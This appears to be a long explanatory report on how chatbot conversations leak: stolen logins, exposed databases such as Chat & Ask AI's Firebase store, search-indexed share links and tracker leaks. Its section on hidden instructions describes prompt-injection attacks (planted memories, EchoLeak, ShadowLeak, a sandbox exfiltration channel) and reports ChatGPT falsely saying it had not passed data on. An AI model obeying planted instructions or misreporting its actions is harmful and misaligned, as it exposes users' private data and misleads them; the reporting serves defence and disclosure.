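A thief with a working login can read an account's chat history without any fault in the provider's software. Thieves usually get logins with an infostealer, a type of malware that copies saved passwords and other sign-in data from an infected computer. People often install one by accident with pirated software or a fake version of a popular program. It collects everything the browser has saved, including logins for banks, shops, email and chatbots, and sends the bundle to its operator. Criminals sell these bundles, which they call logs, to buyers who can search them by website.

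A buyer who signs in to a chatbot account sees what the owner sees, including uploaded files, whatever the service shows of its memory, and every saved conversation, possibly going back years. The buyer can also search the chats for words such as "password", "diagnosis" or "lawyer", whereas strangers affected by the March 2023 bug could not choose what they saw.

The available counts of stolen ChatGPT logins come from security companies that monitor criminal markets. Group-IB reported in June 2023 that it had found saved ChatGPT logins from about 101,000 infected devices in logs traded over the previous year. Almost 27,000 of them appeared in May 2023. In a later report, it counted more than 225,000 such logs for January to October 2023. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index* for 2026 reported that infostealers exposed more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials in 2025.

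These numbers do not form a trend, because they count devices, logs and credentials respectively. One person can appear several times, and some of the passwords no longer work. The counts also don't show how many accounts thieves opened or whether anyone read the chats. Many buyers probably want a paid subscription to use or resell. The true number of stolen logins could be higher, because no company sees every market. Among roughly a billion users, 300,000 is about three in every 10,000.

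In February 2025 a seller on a criminal forum claimed to be selling 20 million OpenAI logins, and many people took this as a sign that someone had broken into the company. KELA, a firm that tracks such markets, compared the seller's sample with its own collection and concluded that the logins came from infostealers, malware that steals passwords from users' computers. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of a breach of its systems. Users whose logins were in the sample faced the same danger either way, but the remedy was to remove the malware from their computers rather than for OpenAI to patch its systems.

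Two-step login is the best-known defence. The service asks for a second proof, such as a code from a phone, so a password alone is not enough. This protects people who reuse a password that has leaked from another site. It works less well against infostealers, because many of them also copy the cookies that keep a browser signed in. A thief who loads a stolen cookie into another browser may be able to skip both the password and the code.

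The stolen cookie stops working once the service ends the session. If the provider lists active sessions, checking them can reveal an unfamiliar device, and logging out everywhere logs out both the thief and the owner. The owner should first clean the infected computer or switch to another device, because changing the password on a computer that is still infected may give the thief the new one. If they sign in to the chatbot through Google, Apple or Microsoft, they have to secure that account as well.

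### Instructions hidden in pages, files and emails

An account's data can also leak while its owner is signed in. If the user asks about a web page, a file or an email, the provider's server adds that text to the model's input, alongside the chat and any memories. The model cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions that someone else planted in the text. Security researchers call these planted instructions indirect prompt injections.

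The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that theft by this method requires three conditions. The assistant must have access to private data, read text that an outsider controls, and have some way of sending data out. Merely requesting a picture or a link from a website can meet the last condition, because the request can pass information to whoever runs the site. Removing any one condition stops the theft, but the conditions come from features that people want: memory, web browsing and connections to other services.

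In September 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how ChatGPT's memory could make a single injection persist. In the ChatGPT app for Mac, an untrusted web page or document could plant a false memory containing instructions. ChatGPT supplied that memory to later chats, so it kept sending copies of the user's new messages to Rehberger's server long after the user had left the page. OpenAI had closed his earlier report about planted memories on the grounds that the issue was not a security vulnerability. After seeing the demonstration, the company blocked the route used to send the messages out, but untrusted material could still plant memories.

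Other assistants had similar faults. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a fault it named EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send out other material available to it, including the content of the chat, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

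The security company Radware found a comparable problem in ChatGPT's deep research feature, which can read a user's Gmail inbox. In its 2025 demonstration, called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in one email made the feature send out personal details from other emails. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or office network could not detect the leak. OpenAI fixed this in the summer of 2025. Radware then found a way around the fix, which it named ZombieAgent. OpenAI closed it in December, and Radware published it in January 2026.

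In 2026 Check Point, another security company, described a leak from the environment in which ChatGPT runs code. The environment was supposed to have no outside connection, but one overlooked channel remained, and a malicious prompt could use it to send out the user's messages and the contents of uploaded files. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had passed the data to anyone, it said it had not. OpenAI finished fixing the flaw in February 2026.

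All of these cases were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the thefts were possible but not how often criminals carried them out. Their sequence suggests that fixing individual routes won't end the problem. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be completely solved. In February 2026 it introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's contact with outside systems. This directly limits the sending of data, but users lose some useful features. They can get part of the same protection by disconnecting apps they don't need and deleting memories they don't recognise.

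### How the three compare

| | How much of a history it exposes | Who can repair the fault | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 bug | Chat titles and perhaps one first message | OpenAI and the maintainers of the Redis library | Only if they were shown someone else's titles, or received OpenAI's email about payment details |
| Stolen login | Everything saved in the account | Mainly the user, by cleaning the device and ending all sessions | Perhaps, from a login alert or an unfamiliar session |
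| Hidden instructions | Whatever the assistant can reach during the task, and later messages too if a planted memory remains | The provider, one route at a time | Rarely, although a planted memory may be visible in the settings |

Of these risks, a stolen login exposes the most data, and users can do the most about it. Deleting old chats leaves less for a thief to find. Deletion would have made little difference in March 2023, because the bug affected people who were using ChatGPT at the time, and it does not stop a hidden instruction from copying new messages as the user types them.

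The provider's ability to identify the victims also differs. After the bug, OpenAI combined several sets of records to work out whose data might have been exposed. A thief using a valid login looks much like the owner on a new device. When a hidden instruction is used, the request comes from the owner's session, so the provider has to recognise that the assistant did something its user never asked for.

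## An open database with 300 million chatbot messages

An unprotected database can expose every user's chat history, while a stolen login exposes only one person's. In January 2026 a security researcher who goes by Harry reported such a database behind Chat & Ask AI, a phone app with a claimed user base of more than 50 million. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, he said he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. Some had asked about ways to kill themselves or wanted help with a suicide note, and others had asked how to make methamphetamine.

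### How any registered user could read every chat

Codeway, the Turkish company that makes the app, used Firebase, a Google service that provides ready-made storage and sign-in. In a more traditional design, an app sends each request to the company's own server, which decides what the user may see and fetches it from the database. Firebase lets the app query the database directly. The access rules the developer writes are then the only safeguard, as Google's *Basic Security Rules* points out.

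A rule is a condition that each request has to meet. Google's *Fix insecure rules* warns developers against this one:

`allow read, write: if request.auth != null`

Here `request.auth` is the requester's sign-in record, which is empty ("null") if they haven't signed in. The rule lets anyone with an account open any record it covers. By 404 Media's description, Chat & Ask AI had a fault of this kind, which a stranger could use as follows:

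1. The stranger finds the address of the app's Firebase project. Every copy of the app contains it, because the app needs it to reach the database.
2. They register as a user. Depending on what the developer allows, this may take a password, a Google account or, with Firebase's anonymous sign-in, no personal details at all.
3. Firebase gives them a valid sign-in record with their own user number.
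4. They ask the database for another user's chats.
5. The database checks that they have signed in and returns the chats. It never compares their user number with the owner's.
6. A short program repeats the request for every other user.

The repair is to add the missing comparison:

`allow read, write: if request.auth != null && request.auth.uid == userId`

Now the requester's number has to match the number on the record, so a stranger who registers can open only their own, empty history.

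As 404 Media writes, Firebase makes it easy "by default" for anyone to become an authenticated user, but these users can access other people's data only if the developer's rules allow it. According to Google, the default rules for a new database of the type in these examples deny everyone access. Developers often loosen the rules while they build an app, and Google reminds them to tighten them before release.

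Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) and Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* describe an even simpler fault, with rules set to "public", which would have let people in without registering. 404 Media's version is probably more accurate, because it had spoken to Harry and seen emails about the case. In that version an intruder would have had to register first, which takes about a minute. If the rule covered writing as well as reading, as Google's example does, a stranger could also have altered or deleted chats.

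### What tied the messages to people

The database contained a file for each user. 404 Media's list of the contents does not include names or email addresses, but heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* mentions both. That article describes the app's entry in Firehound, a public registry of leaking apps that Harry set up with the security lab CovertLabs.

| Stored item | Source | How far it identifies the user |
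|---|---|---|
| Name and email address | Firehound's entry, as heise online reports it | Directly |
| Complete chat history | 404 Media and Firehound's entry | Through whatever the user typed |
| Time of each chat | 404 Media | Only in combination with other records |
| Name the user gave the chatbot | 404 Media | Hardly at all, unless it is unusual |
| Choice of model and its settings | 404 Media | Hardly at all |

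The evidence for a direct account identifier therefore comes from the discoverer's own registry. That evidence also does not show how many of the files contained a name or an email address.

Even a file without either kept one person's chats together. The Chat & Ask AI figures work out to an average of only about 12 messages per user, far shorter histories than the ChatGPT ones Zaman and Garimella studied. Many people presumably tried the app once or twice and left. But a single question about suicide is enough to harm someone if the file also has their email address.

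### How solid the numbers are

Harry's totals changed between January and February. 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data* gave the registry's first count as more than 406 million records from over 18 million users. In a post that AppleInsider's *Highly insecure AI apps in the App Store* quotes, Harry put the number of messages at 380 million. By the time he spoke to 404 Media, his totals were 300 million messages and more than 25 million users.

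Some of the 406 million records may not have been messages, but that doesn't explain why one number went down and the other went up. No independent count exists. The order of magnitude is probably right, and the exposure would be very large with either total.

Harry extracted and analysed only a sample of one million messages from 60,000 users, about 0.3% of the messages and 0.2% of the users. The sample is good evidence of the kind of data the files contained, but it can't confirm the totals, which depend on his count of the whole database. It averages 17 messages per user, while the earlier totals imply 21 and the later ones 12.

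### Codeway's response

Harry alerted Codeway on 20 January 2026, according to Hackread, and the company reportedly fixed the fault across all its apps within hours. Malwarebytes reports that the exposure also affected users of Codeway's other apps. Codeway did not answer Fox News's request for comment before publication.

Repairing the database within hours was a good response, but it also suggests that writing the rules properly in the first place would have taken little work. The repair did nothing about copies that someone might already have made, so criminals could have none of the messages or all 300 million. Hackread notes that the database may have been open for a long time before Harry found it, and that it is hard to establish whether anyone else copied the data.

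The registry may have added to the risk. Firehound named apps publicly until their developers fixed the fault, so a listed app's data might still be open. CovertLabs restricted the detailed results to approved people, giving priority to journalists, police and security professionals, but the public pages showed how the exposed databases were organised. Such publicity puts pressure on developers who ignore private warnings, but it also helps thieves find exposed data.

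Harry had built a tool that scans apps for this fault, and it found the fault in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he tested. It is unclear how he chose them, so this result is not an estimate of how common the fault is across the App Store. The registry's ratio, 196 leaking apps out of 198, is even less useful for that, because the registry's purpose is to list apps that leak.

Apple had approved all of these apps. According to heise online, Apple's reviewers look for malware and breaches of its development rules, but apparently don't inspect the databases that apps connect to. Users therefore can't judge from an app's presence in the App Store, or its high chart ranking, how safely the developer stores their chats.

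### Why a wrapper app adds a second copy

Chat & Ask AI is a wrapper app. Its users could choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but Codeway stored their conversations in its own database.

If someone picks an OpenAI model in the app and asks about a lump they have found, the app saves the question in Codeway's database and sends it to OpenAI under Codeway's developer account. The app also saves the model's reply. OpenAI may keep its own copy of the exchange for a time to check for abuse, in which case a thief could get the text by breaking into either company's systems.

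The model maker's terms cover only the model maker's copy of a chat. Opting out of training or deleting old conversations in a user's own ChatGPT account does not affect messages sent through the developer's app, because those messages never pass through that account. Even if the developer had arranged zero data retention with OpenAI, that agreement would not cover the developer's own database. A user who sees "ChatGPT" or "Claude" in a menu could easily miss this.

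The arrangement has one privacy advantage, which is that the model maker receives the request from the developer and does not need to learn who the user is. With Chat & Ask AI, this gave users little protection because the names and email addresses that the registry described were in the same place as the chats.

Wrapper developers can also leak the keys to their systems. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) examined popular companion and chatbot apps for Android and found one with the developer's OpenAI token and a Google Cloud private key in its code. Anyone can unpack an Android app and read such keys. They could then use the OpenAI token to run requests at the developer's expense, and the Google key to read stored data if the developer had given it permission to do so.

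People can use an intermediary without choosing one. WotNot, a startup with a reported 3,000 business customers, lets companies build chatbots for their own websites, so someone who uploads a CV to an employer's chatbot has no reason to know that WotNot exists. Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* (2024) describes an open WotNot storage area that contained identity documents, CVs and medical records, and calls the setup "an extra link in the chain".

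When people use the model maker's own app instead of a third-party app, one fewer company holds a copy of their chats. Those chats can still be exposed if the model maker leaves its own database open, as DeepSeek did in January 2025.

### 302.ai, Vyro AI and DeepSeek

Headlines about exposed databases usually give the amount of data that outsiders could access rather than the amount anyone took, which is often unknown.

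| Service | What outsiders could reach | What the discoverer copied | What others took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat & Ask AI | About 300 million messages from more than 25 million users | One million messages from 60,000 users | Unknown |
| 302.ai | 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs | Unknown | Unknown; the discoverer found no sign of malicious access |
| Vyro AI | 116 GB of logs, covering two to seven days at a time | Unknown | Unknown |
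| DeepSeek | More than a million log entries | Unknown, but the discoverer says it ran only queries that list what is there | Unknown |

302.ai resells access to models from several companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. In October 2026 the news and research site Cybernews announced that it had found a 302.ai storage area on Microsoft's Azure cloud open to the public. It held 22.72 terabytes, but about 98% of that was images, video and audio, according to figures in Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Chat logs made up under 1% of the files.

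Those logs contained prompts and replies, along with the time, model and cost of each exchange. Some also included dates of birth, home addresses and contact details, which users had probably typed themselves. More than 26,000 compressed archives contained more conversation material, including files users had attached.

Several of the logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a well-known sex doll maker. Like WotNot's customers, the doll maker's customers had contacted a shop, and their messages ended up with a company they had never dealt with. 302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews got in touch. The finding of no malicious access is only mildly reassuring, because outside researchers can't normally see who else has opened a storage area. The owner may be able to, if it kept access records.

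The Vyro AI exposure involved less text but could have given access to more. Vyro AI, based in Pakistan, makes the image generator ImagineArt and the chatbots Chatly and Chatbotx. On 22 April 2025, Cybernews found the company's log database with no password. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) credits the original report to Cybernews journalist Paulina Okunytė.

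Besides prompts, the logs contained bearer tokens, which keep a user signed in much as a cookie does. Someone who found a token could have opened that account and read its entire chat history, including chats from before the logs began. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) points out that they could also have bought AI credits at the owner's expense.

The 116 GB figure probably understates how much data a thief could have collected. Search engines that list internet-connected devices had indexed the database in mid-February, more than nine weeks before Cybernews found it. If the database held at most seven days of logs at a time, its contents had been replaced about nine times by then, and a thief who returned every couple of days could have copied all of them. The risk also continued after the discovery. Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive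 User Data from Unsecured Server* dates the first disclosure to 22 July, three months later.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, develops its own models and runs its own chatbot. Its app had just reached the top of Apple's App Store when the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's security. Wiz listed about 30 DeepSeek web addresses and checked them for connections other than those websites normally use. Within minutes it found a database that required no password and let anyone run commands from a browser. One table contained more than a million log entries dating from 6 January 2025, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's own systems.

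The number of log entries doesn't show how many conversations were exposed, and Wiz did not estimate how many users the entries covered. Its list of the table's columns doesn't include a name or an email address, so it isn't clear how easily a reader could have linked a chat to a person. But an intruder would have had full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Nolan (2025) covered the finding on 31 January in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users' chat histories*.

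The open databases at Vyro AI and DeepSeek contained operating logs, which engineers use to find faults, rather than the chat history that users see in the app.

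## Shared conversations that appeared in search engines

Since 2023, shared chats from Bard, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude have turned up in search engines. Codeway and the other companies with open databases exposed chats by mistake, but users publish shared chats themselves by pressing a button. They usually want to show the chat to a friend or colleague, and strangers then find it too.

### How a share link works

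When a user clicks "Share", the service copies the conversation to a web page with its own address. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* describes a typical arrangement, in which the copy contains the chat up to that moment and anyone with the address can open it without an account. Later messages stay private unless the user updates the copy, and attached files are not included. The copy does include the chatbot's replies, which can contain details the user never typed. For example, if Claude has drawn on someone's linked financial accounts, viewers can see any figures in its replies.

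A shared conversation's page has no password. Its only protection is its address, a long random string that nobody could guess, and this protection ends once someone posts the address in public. Search engines find pages with crawlers, programs that follow links from one page to the next. A crawler can find a share link in a forum or social media post, or in a list of pages that the provider publishes. Providers can ask search engines not to list a page by adding a "noindex" instruction to it.

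### ChatGPT's "discoverable" checkbox

In 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users the option to allow shared conversations to appear in search engines. After someone created a share link, ChatGPT showed an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the line "Allows it to be shown in web searches" below it.

That July, Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations* reported that a Google search for part of the address common to all ChatGPT share links brought up nearly 4,500 conversations. Many contained nothing personal, but in others people described addiction, physical abuse or serious mental illness.

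OpenAI withdrew the option on 31 July. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it "a short-lived experiment" to help people find useful conversations, and said it gave users too many chances to share things by accident. OpenAI also began having the pages removed from search engines. PCMag's *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google* found that the pages no longer appeared in Google but still appeared in Bing and DuckDuckGo.

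By then other people had made copies. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a collection that one researcher had copied automatically from the web. It included confidential contracts and a draft of a last message to an ex-girlfriend. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) lists passport numbers, medical records and job histories among the details exposed that summer.

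404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported another set of chats on the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages. A chat could still have been saved there if the user left ChatGPT's box unticked because, as Anthropic warns its own users, a noindex instruction doesn't apply to copies made by archives.

These three counts don't show the problem growing. The 4,500 chats were the results of one search, the 100,000 were one researcher's collection, and the 130,000 came from several chatbots. The same chat could be in all three counts.

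### Bard, Grok and Meta AI

In the earliest of these cases, in 2023, conversations with Google's chatbot Bard (later renamed Gemini) appeared in Google's search results. Nezhad and colleagues note that reports traced this to Bard's share function. Google then blocked the shared pages from its index. Because Google ran both the chatbot and the search engine, unfamiliarity with how search works is unlikely to explain the mistake.

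Clicking "share" in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, published the chat on Grok's website and made it available to search engines, with no separate checkbox for search visibility. In August 2025, Forbes (2025) found that Google had indexed an estimated 370,000 or more of these chats. Fortune (2025) reported that they included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password.

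The Grok figure is Google's rough estimate, but it is about 80 times the number of results Fast Company got for ChatGPT, which has far more users. The most likely reason for the difference is that ChatGPT users had to tick a second box.

Meta AI users could expose their chats without a search engine because the app had a "Post to feed" button that put a conversation on a public feed. The iPhone app showed this feed on its opening screen. In June 2025, people posted text, audio clips and images there, seemingly by accident, according to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026).

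### Claude's conflicting instructions

Forbes reported in September 2025 that search engines had listed hundreds of Claude chats, and Anthropic got them removed. It happened again over the weekend of 25 and 26 July 2026, when Reddit users found a search phrase that made Google return a long list of shared Claude conversations. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, reports that some contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The list also included Artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make with Claude, but Nolan gives no total.

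By Monday afternoon, Axios could find Artifacts but no conversations on Google. Many of the conversations still opened for anyone who already had the link.

Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* offers a technical explanation. Anthropic used noindex, but it also used robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site not to open. The two worked against each other:

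1. Someone posts a Claude share link on a public page.
2. Google's crawler finds the address there.
3. The robots.txt file tells the crawler not to open shared chats.
4. The crawler obeys, so it never reads the noindex instruction on the page.
5. Google may list the address anyway, because robots.txt controls what a crawler opens and not what the search engine lists.

The Journal found these settings on 27 July but could not establish what they had been when Google first found the links. Other outlets had reported that the pages had no noindex instruction.

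If the explanation is right, Google held the addresses of these chats but not their text, so a search for a person's name would have been unlikely to find a chat about that person. However, a stranger could still search Google for all of Claude's share links and open them one by one.

Anthropic now tells users on its help page that every shared chat has a noindex instruction and that the major search engines honour it. Their crawlers can read the instruction only if Anthropic lets them open the page.

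### What 100,000 shared chats contained

Journalists picked out the most striking chats. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common private data was across a whole collection of shared chats. In August 2025 they searched web archives and search indexes for addresses that looked like share links from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. They found 123,961 links, retrieved 102,627 conversations and analysed 100,342. To avoid helping others harvest such chats, they withheld the details of their method and promised to delete the data after publication.

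The researchers kept only what the users had typed. Software replaced items with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, with placeholders. A model running on the researchers' own computer, gpt-oss:20b, then searched for 44 kinds of private data. It flagged 9,623 disclosures in 8,131 conversations (8.1% of all conversations).

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations analysed | 87,035 | 10,736 | 2,571 |
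| Conversations with private data | 6,135 | 1,051 | 945 |
| Rate | 7.0% | 9.8% | 36.8% |

The Copilot rate comes from a small sample, and Copilot links may have reached the archives by a different route, such as workplace pages, so the rate doesn't show that Copilot users are more careless. The overall figure mostly reflects ChatGPT, which supplied 87% of the conversations.

Of the disclosures, 8,846 fell into a single category. The main categories were:

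| Private data | Disclosures | Share of the 8,846 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 3,485 | 39% |
| Names, jobs, family and similar details | 2,217 | 25% |
| Official ID and account numbers | 1,030 | 12% |
| Contact details | 829 | 9% |
| Financial data | 447 | 5% |
| Health | 327 | 4% |
| Passwords, access keys and tokens | 250 | 3% |

The model also gave each disclosure three scores from 1 to 4, for how sensitive it was, how directly it identified someone, and how exposed the actual information was. It rated 76% of disclosures as low risk, 21% as high and 2.6% as critical. A low rating required all three scores to be 1 or 2, but under the study's rules any real value in a public chat scored 4 for exposure. So either three-quarters of the disclosures only mentioned private matters, or the model applied the rules loosely. The 2,231 high and critical cases are more worrying, but not all of them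 are leaks, because under the same rules a question about the format of US social security numbers counts as high risk.

Three privacy experts checked 200 conversations by hand and found private data in 100 of them. The model had flagged 69 of those, and had wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. That 14% false-positive rate can't hold for the whole collection, because it would have produced about 14,000 wrongly flagged conversations, and the model flagged only 8,131 in total. The 200 were evidently not typical of the collection, so their error rates can't be used to correct the 8.1% figure.

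The model's counts for location and personal details are unreliable. It reported location data in 24 of the 200 conversations, while the experts averaged about 12, because it often treated the name of a city as identifying. It found personal details such as jobs and employers in 40, while the experts averaged 68. Location probably shouldn't rank first in the table.

Mollaeefar and colleagues consider 8% a lower bound, and they are probably right. The model missed nearly a third of the cases that the experts found. The study also left out uploaded files and the chatbot's replies, although the manual check found CVs, medical prescriptions, and replies that revealed what the chatbot had retained from earlier conversations. People presumably share their less private chats, so the rate among unshared chats could be higher.

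Long conversations were riskier. The researchers split those longer than about 15,000 characters into pieces for the model, and 20% of these 2,036 conversations contained private data. Of the disclosures in them, 60% came in the last quarter of the conversation. Users may relax as a chat goes on, or they may need to give specifics once the chatbot gets to the details of a task, but the study can't separate these explanations. Someone who rereads only the beginning of a long chat before sharing it will miss most of the private material.

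### What the screens told users

OpenAI and Anthropic both said in their defense that users had chosen to share their conversations. Critics replied that users hadn't understood what they were choosing. The on-screen wording supports the companies in some cases and the critics in others.

| Screen | What it told the user | Did it mention search engines? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | "Make this chat discoverable", then "Allows it to be shown in web searches" | Yes |
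| Grok, 2025 | Nothing, according to Forbes | No |
| Meta AI, August 2025 | The button shares the chat "to the public feed so anyone can see it" | No, though a feed doesn't depend on them |
| Claude chats, 2026 | The link is public, and "anyone with the link can view" | No |
| Claude Artifacts, 2026 | "accessible to anyone on the internet and potentially visible in search engine results" | Yes |

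OpenAI's defence is accurate in that users had to create a link and then tick a box. But Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, thinks the confusion was reasonable because "discoverable" is jargon and many people click through any box that stands between them and what they want. He also points out that hardly anyone sharing a chat with a friend would want it on Google as well, so a user could sensibly conclude that the option meant something else.

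Nobody has measured how many people ticked the box that let search engines show their shared chats by mistake, and some certainly meant to make them public. But few people would knowingly put an account of their own trauma on Google, and OpenAI decided that the risk of accidental sharing outweighed the option's benefit.

The defence that users chose to share their chats does not hold for Grok, because nothing on the screen told them that creating a link would also open the chat to search engines.

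Claude's case is less clear. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that its links are "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Whole Bunch of People's Claude Chats Are Publicly Accessible Online*, recalls that one user whom Forbes traced in 2025 denied posting the material online. Both accounts can be true, because a user can choose to share a chat with one person, who then posts the link without telling them.

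Claude's share screen was also ambiguous. The word "public" is a fair warning, but someone who plans to send the link to one colleague can read "anyone with the link" as a limit on who will see the chat. Schneier, in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, sums up Anthropic's position as "it's not their problem". But Anthropic was responsible for at least the conflicting instructions on its website, which users could not see or change.

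Google places the responsibility on the chatbot companies. It told Ars Technica that OpenAI was fully responsible for the indexing (*ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*), and in 2026 it said again that search engines don't decide which pages are public. This is a strong argument in the ChatGPT case, where OpenAI had deliberately opened shared chats to search engines. With Claude, however, Google could still list pages that Anthropic wanted to keep out of search results, even though it obeyed Anthropic's robots.txt file.

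Clearer wording is only a partial safeguard. Meta's button was clearly worded by the time Willison captured the screen in August 2025, although Meta may have rewritten it after the accidental posts in June. The Artifact screen was even clearer, yet Axios found infrastructure diagrams and clinical trial plans among the indexed Artifacts. Their creators may not have minded, but some of these documents look like internal work.

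A more reliable fix is a link that opens only for chosen people. Anthropic already offers this to businesses on its Team and Enterprise plans, where viewers have to sign in and outsiders need an email invitation. People on its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans can create only public links.

### People named in the text

The ChatGPT pages did not show who had written them, but many users had identified themselves in the text. In the collection that 404 Media examined, a business owner named the business while asking for a contract. If a search engine has indexed the full text of such a chat, an employer who looks up an applicant's name could come across the chat by accident.

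The text can also name people who have never used the chatbot. Harrison Dupré found Claude material on Google that included an apparent medical report on a real patient, clinical trial results with patients' names, employee reviews, and the names and phone numbers of primary-school children. Mollaeefar and colleagues counted 1,492 disclosures of names in their collection but did not separate users' own names from other people's, so the number of other people exposed is unknown.

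Suppose a manager gives Claude notes on an employee, asks it to write a performance review and sends the share link to a colleague, who posts it in a public forum. The manager at least saw the word "public" on the screen, but the employee had no such warning, may not have a Claude account, and probably won't learn that the page exists unless someone mentions it.

The manager can disable the link at once by turning off sharing in Claude's settings, although an Artifact made in the same chat has to be unpublished separately. The search result may remain for a while. Search Engine Journal writes that users can't submit a removal request themselves, but Anthropic directs them to a Google tool for reporting outdated results, which can get the result removed sooner once the page is gone. If an archive has saved a copy, the manager has to ask the archive to delete it.

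The employee can't turn off the link, so they would have to persuade the manager, Anthropic or the archive to act, or ask Google to hide the result. According to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*, Google removes results only in limited circumstances, which depend largely on local law. Even if Google hides the result, other search engines may still list the page.

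The manager could have avoided this by copying the finished review into a secure document, as Harrison Dupré recommends, and sending that instead of a link to the whole chat.

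## Advertising and analytics trackers on chatbot websites

Third-party trackers can send parts of a chat to other companies as the user types, even if the user never presses a share button. Website owners install them to count visitors, find faults and learn whether their advertisements work. In spring 2026, two research groups, at the University of California, Davis and Stony Brook University in New York, recorded what the trackers on chatbot sites sent out. Both found words from users' prompts in the data, and on some sites the entire prompt.

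### From sign-up to match

A visitor's browser runs a tracker's code together with the site's own, so the tracker can read whatever is on the page. It usually reports at least the page's address and title (the text on the browser tab).

On a shop's website the title might be "Men's Running Shoes", which reveals little. A chat's title reveals more, because it often comes from the prompt. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, the Stony Brook study, describe how a tracker can connect such a title to a person. With an invented user called Dana, it works like this:

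1. Dana opens the chatbot's site. Her browser loads the tracker, which stores a cookie with a random number in it.
2. She signs up with her email address. The tracker copies the address from the form and sends it to the tracking company, along with the cookie's number.
3. She writes that she feels anxious and can't sleep. The chatbot answers, and the service names the chat "Anxiety and Sleep Problems".
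4. She looks at an older chat and then returns to this one. The site treats each chat as a separate page, so the tracker registers a page view and sends the title and address with the same number.
5. The tracking company now holds an email address and a chat title under one number, and can join them.

Some trackers send a hash of a user's email address, a code computed from it, instead of the address itself. This offers little protection because the same address always produces the same code, so a company that already has the address can compute the code and look for a match.

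Meta may be able to identify people without their email address. Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed against OpenAI, describes how Meta's tracker, the Meta Pixel, does this with cookies. If someone has logged in to Facebook in the same browser, the browser sends Meta a cookie containing their Facebook ID. If they have recently logged out, it sends another cookie containing an encrypted version of the ID.

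Session replay trackers record the contents of a page so that the site's owner can play back the visit. On a chatbot's page, those contents include the conversation.

### The UC Davis study

In April 2026, Jazlan and colleagues ran the UC Davis study, which tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me." They created a new account on each site and recorded Chrome's traffic until the answer was complete. They then decoded the recordings and searched them for the prompt, the chat's title and web address, and the test user's name and email address. Chrome lacks the built-in tracking protection of Safari and Firefox, so people who use those browsers may expose less.

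In total, the 17 sites that shared information sent it to companies with 47 different owners. Twelve of the sites sent data to advertising companies. SeaArt, an image generator that also has a chatbot, contacted 13 advertising companies in a single session, including Amazon, Pinterest and Yandex.

The three sites that contacted no outside company were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, which belongs to the search company DuckDuckGo. This result is less reassuring for Gemini and Meta AI, because their owners run two of the world's largest advertising businesses. Gemini sent its page titles to Google Analytics, but the researchers didn't count this as sharing with a third party because Google owns both.

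Jazlan and colleagues found the most serious leaks on Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn. All three sent the exact prompt and readable parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service. ChatOn, for example, sent a sentence recommending pharmacies that sell pregnancy tests. Clarity also captured the user's name and email address because the sites displayed them on the page. Microsoft's own Copilot sends data to Clarity too, but the researchers found no readable conversation text in it.

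Genspark also passed the prompt to Google in a second way, by including the user's exact words in its request for a map of nearby places. If the user had signed in to Google in the same browser, Google could have linked those words to their account. Genspark could have avoided this by looking up the places on its own server and sending Google only the coordinates.

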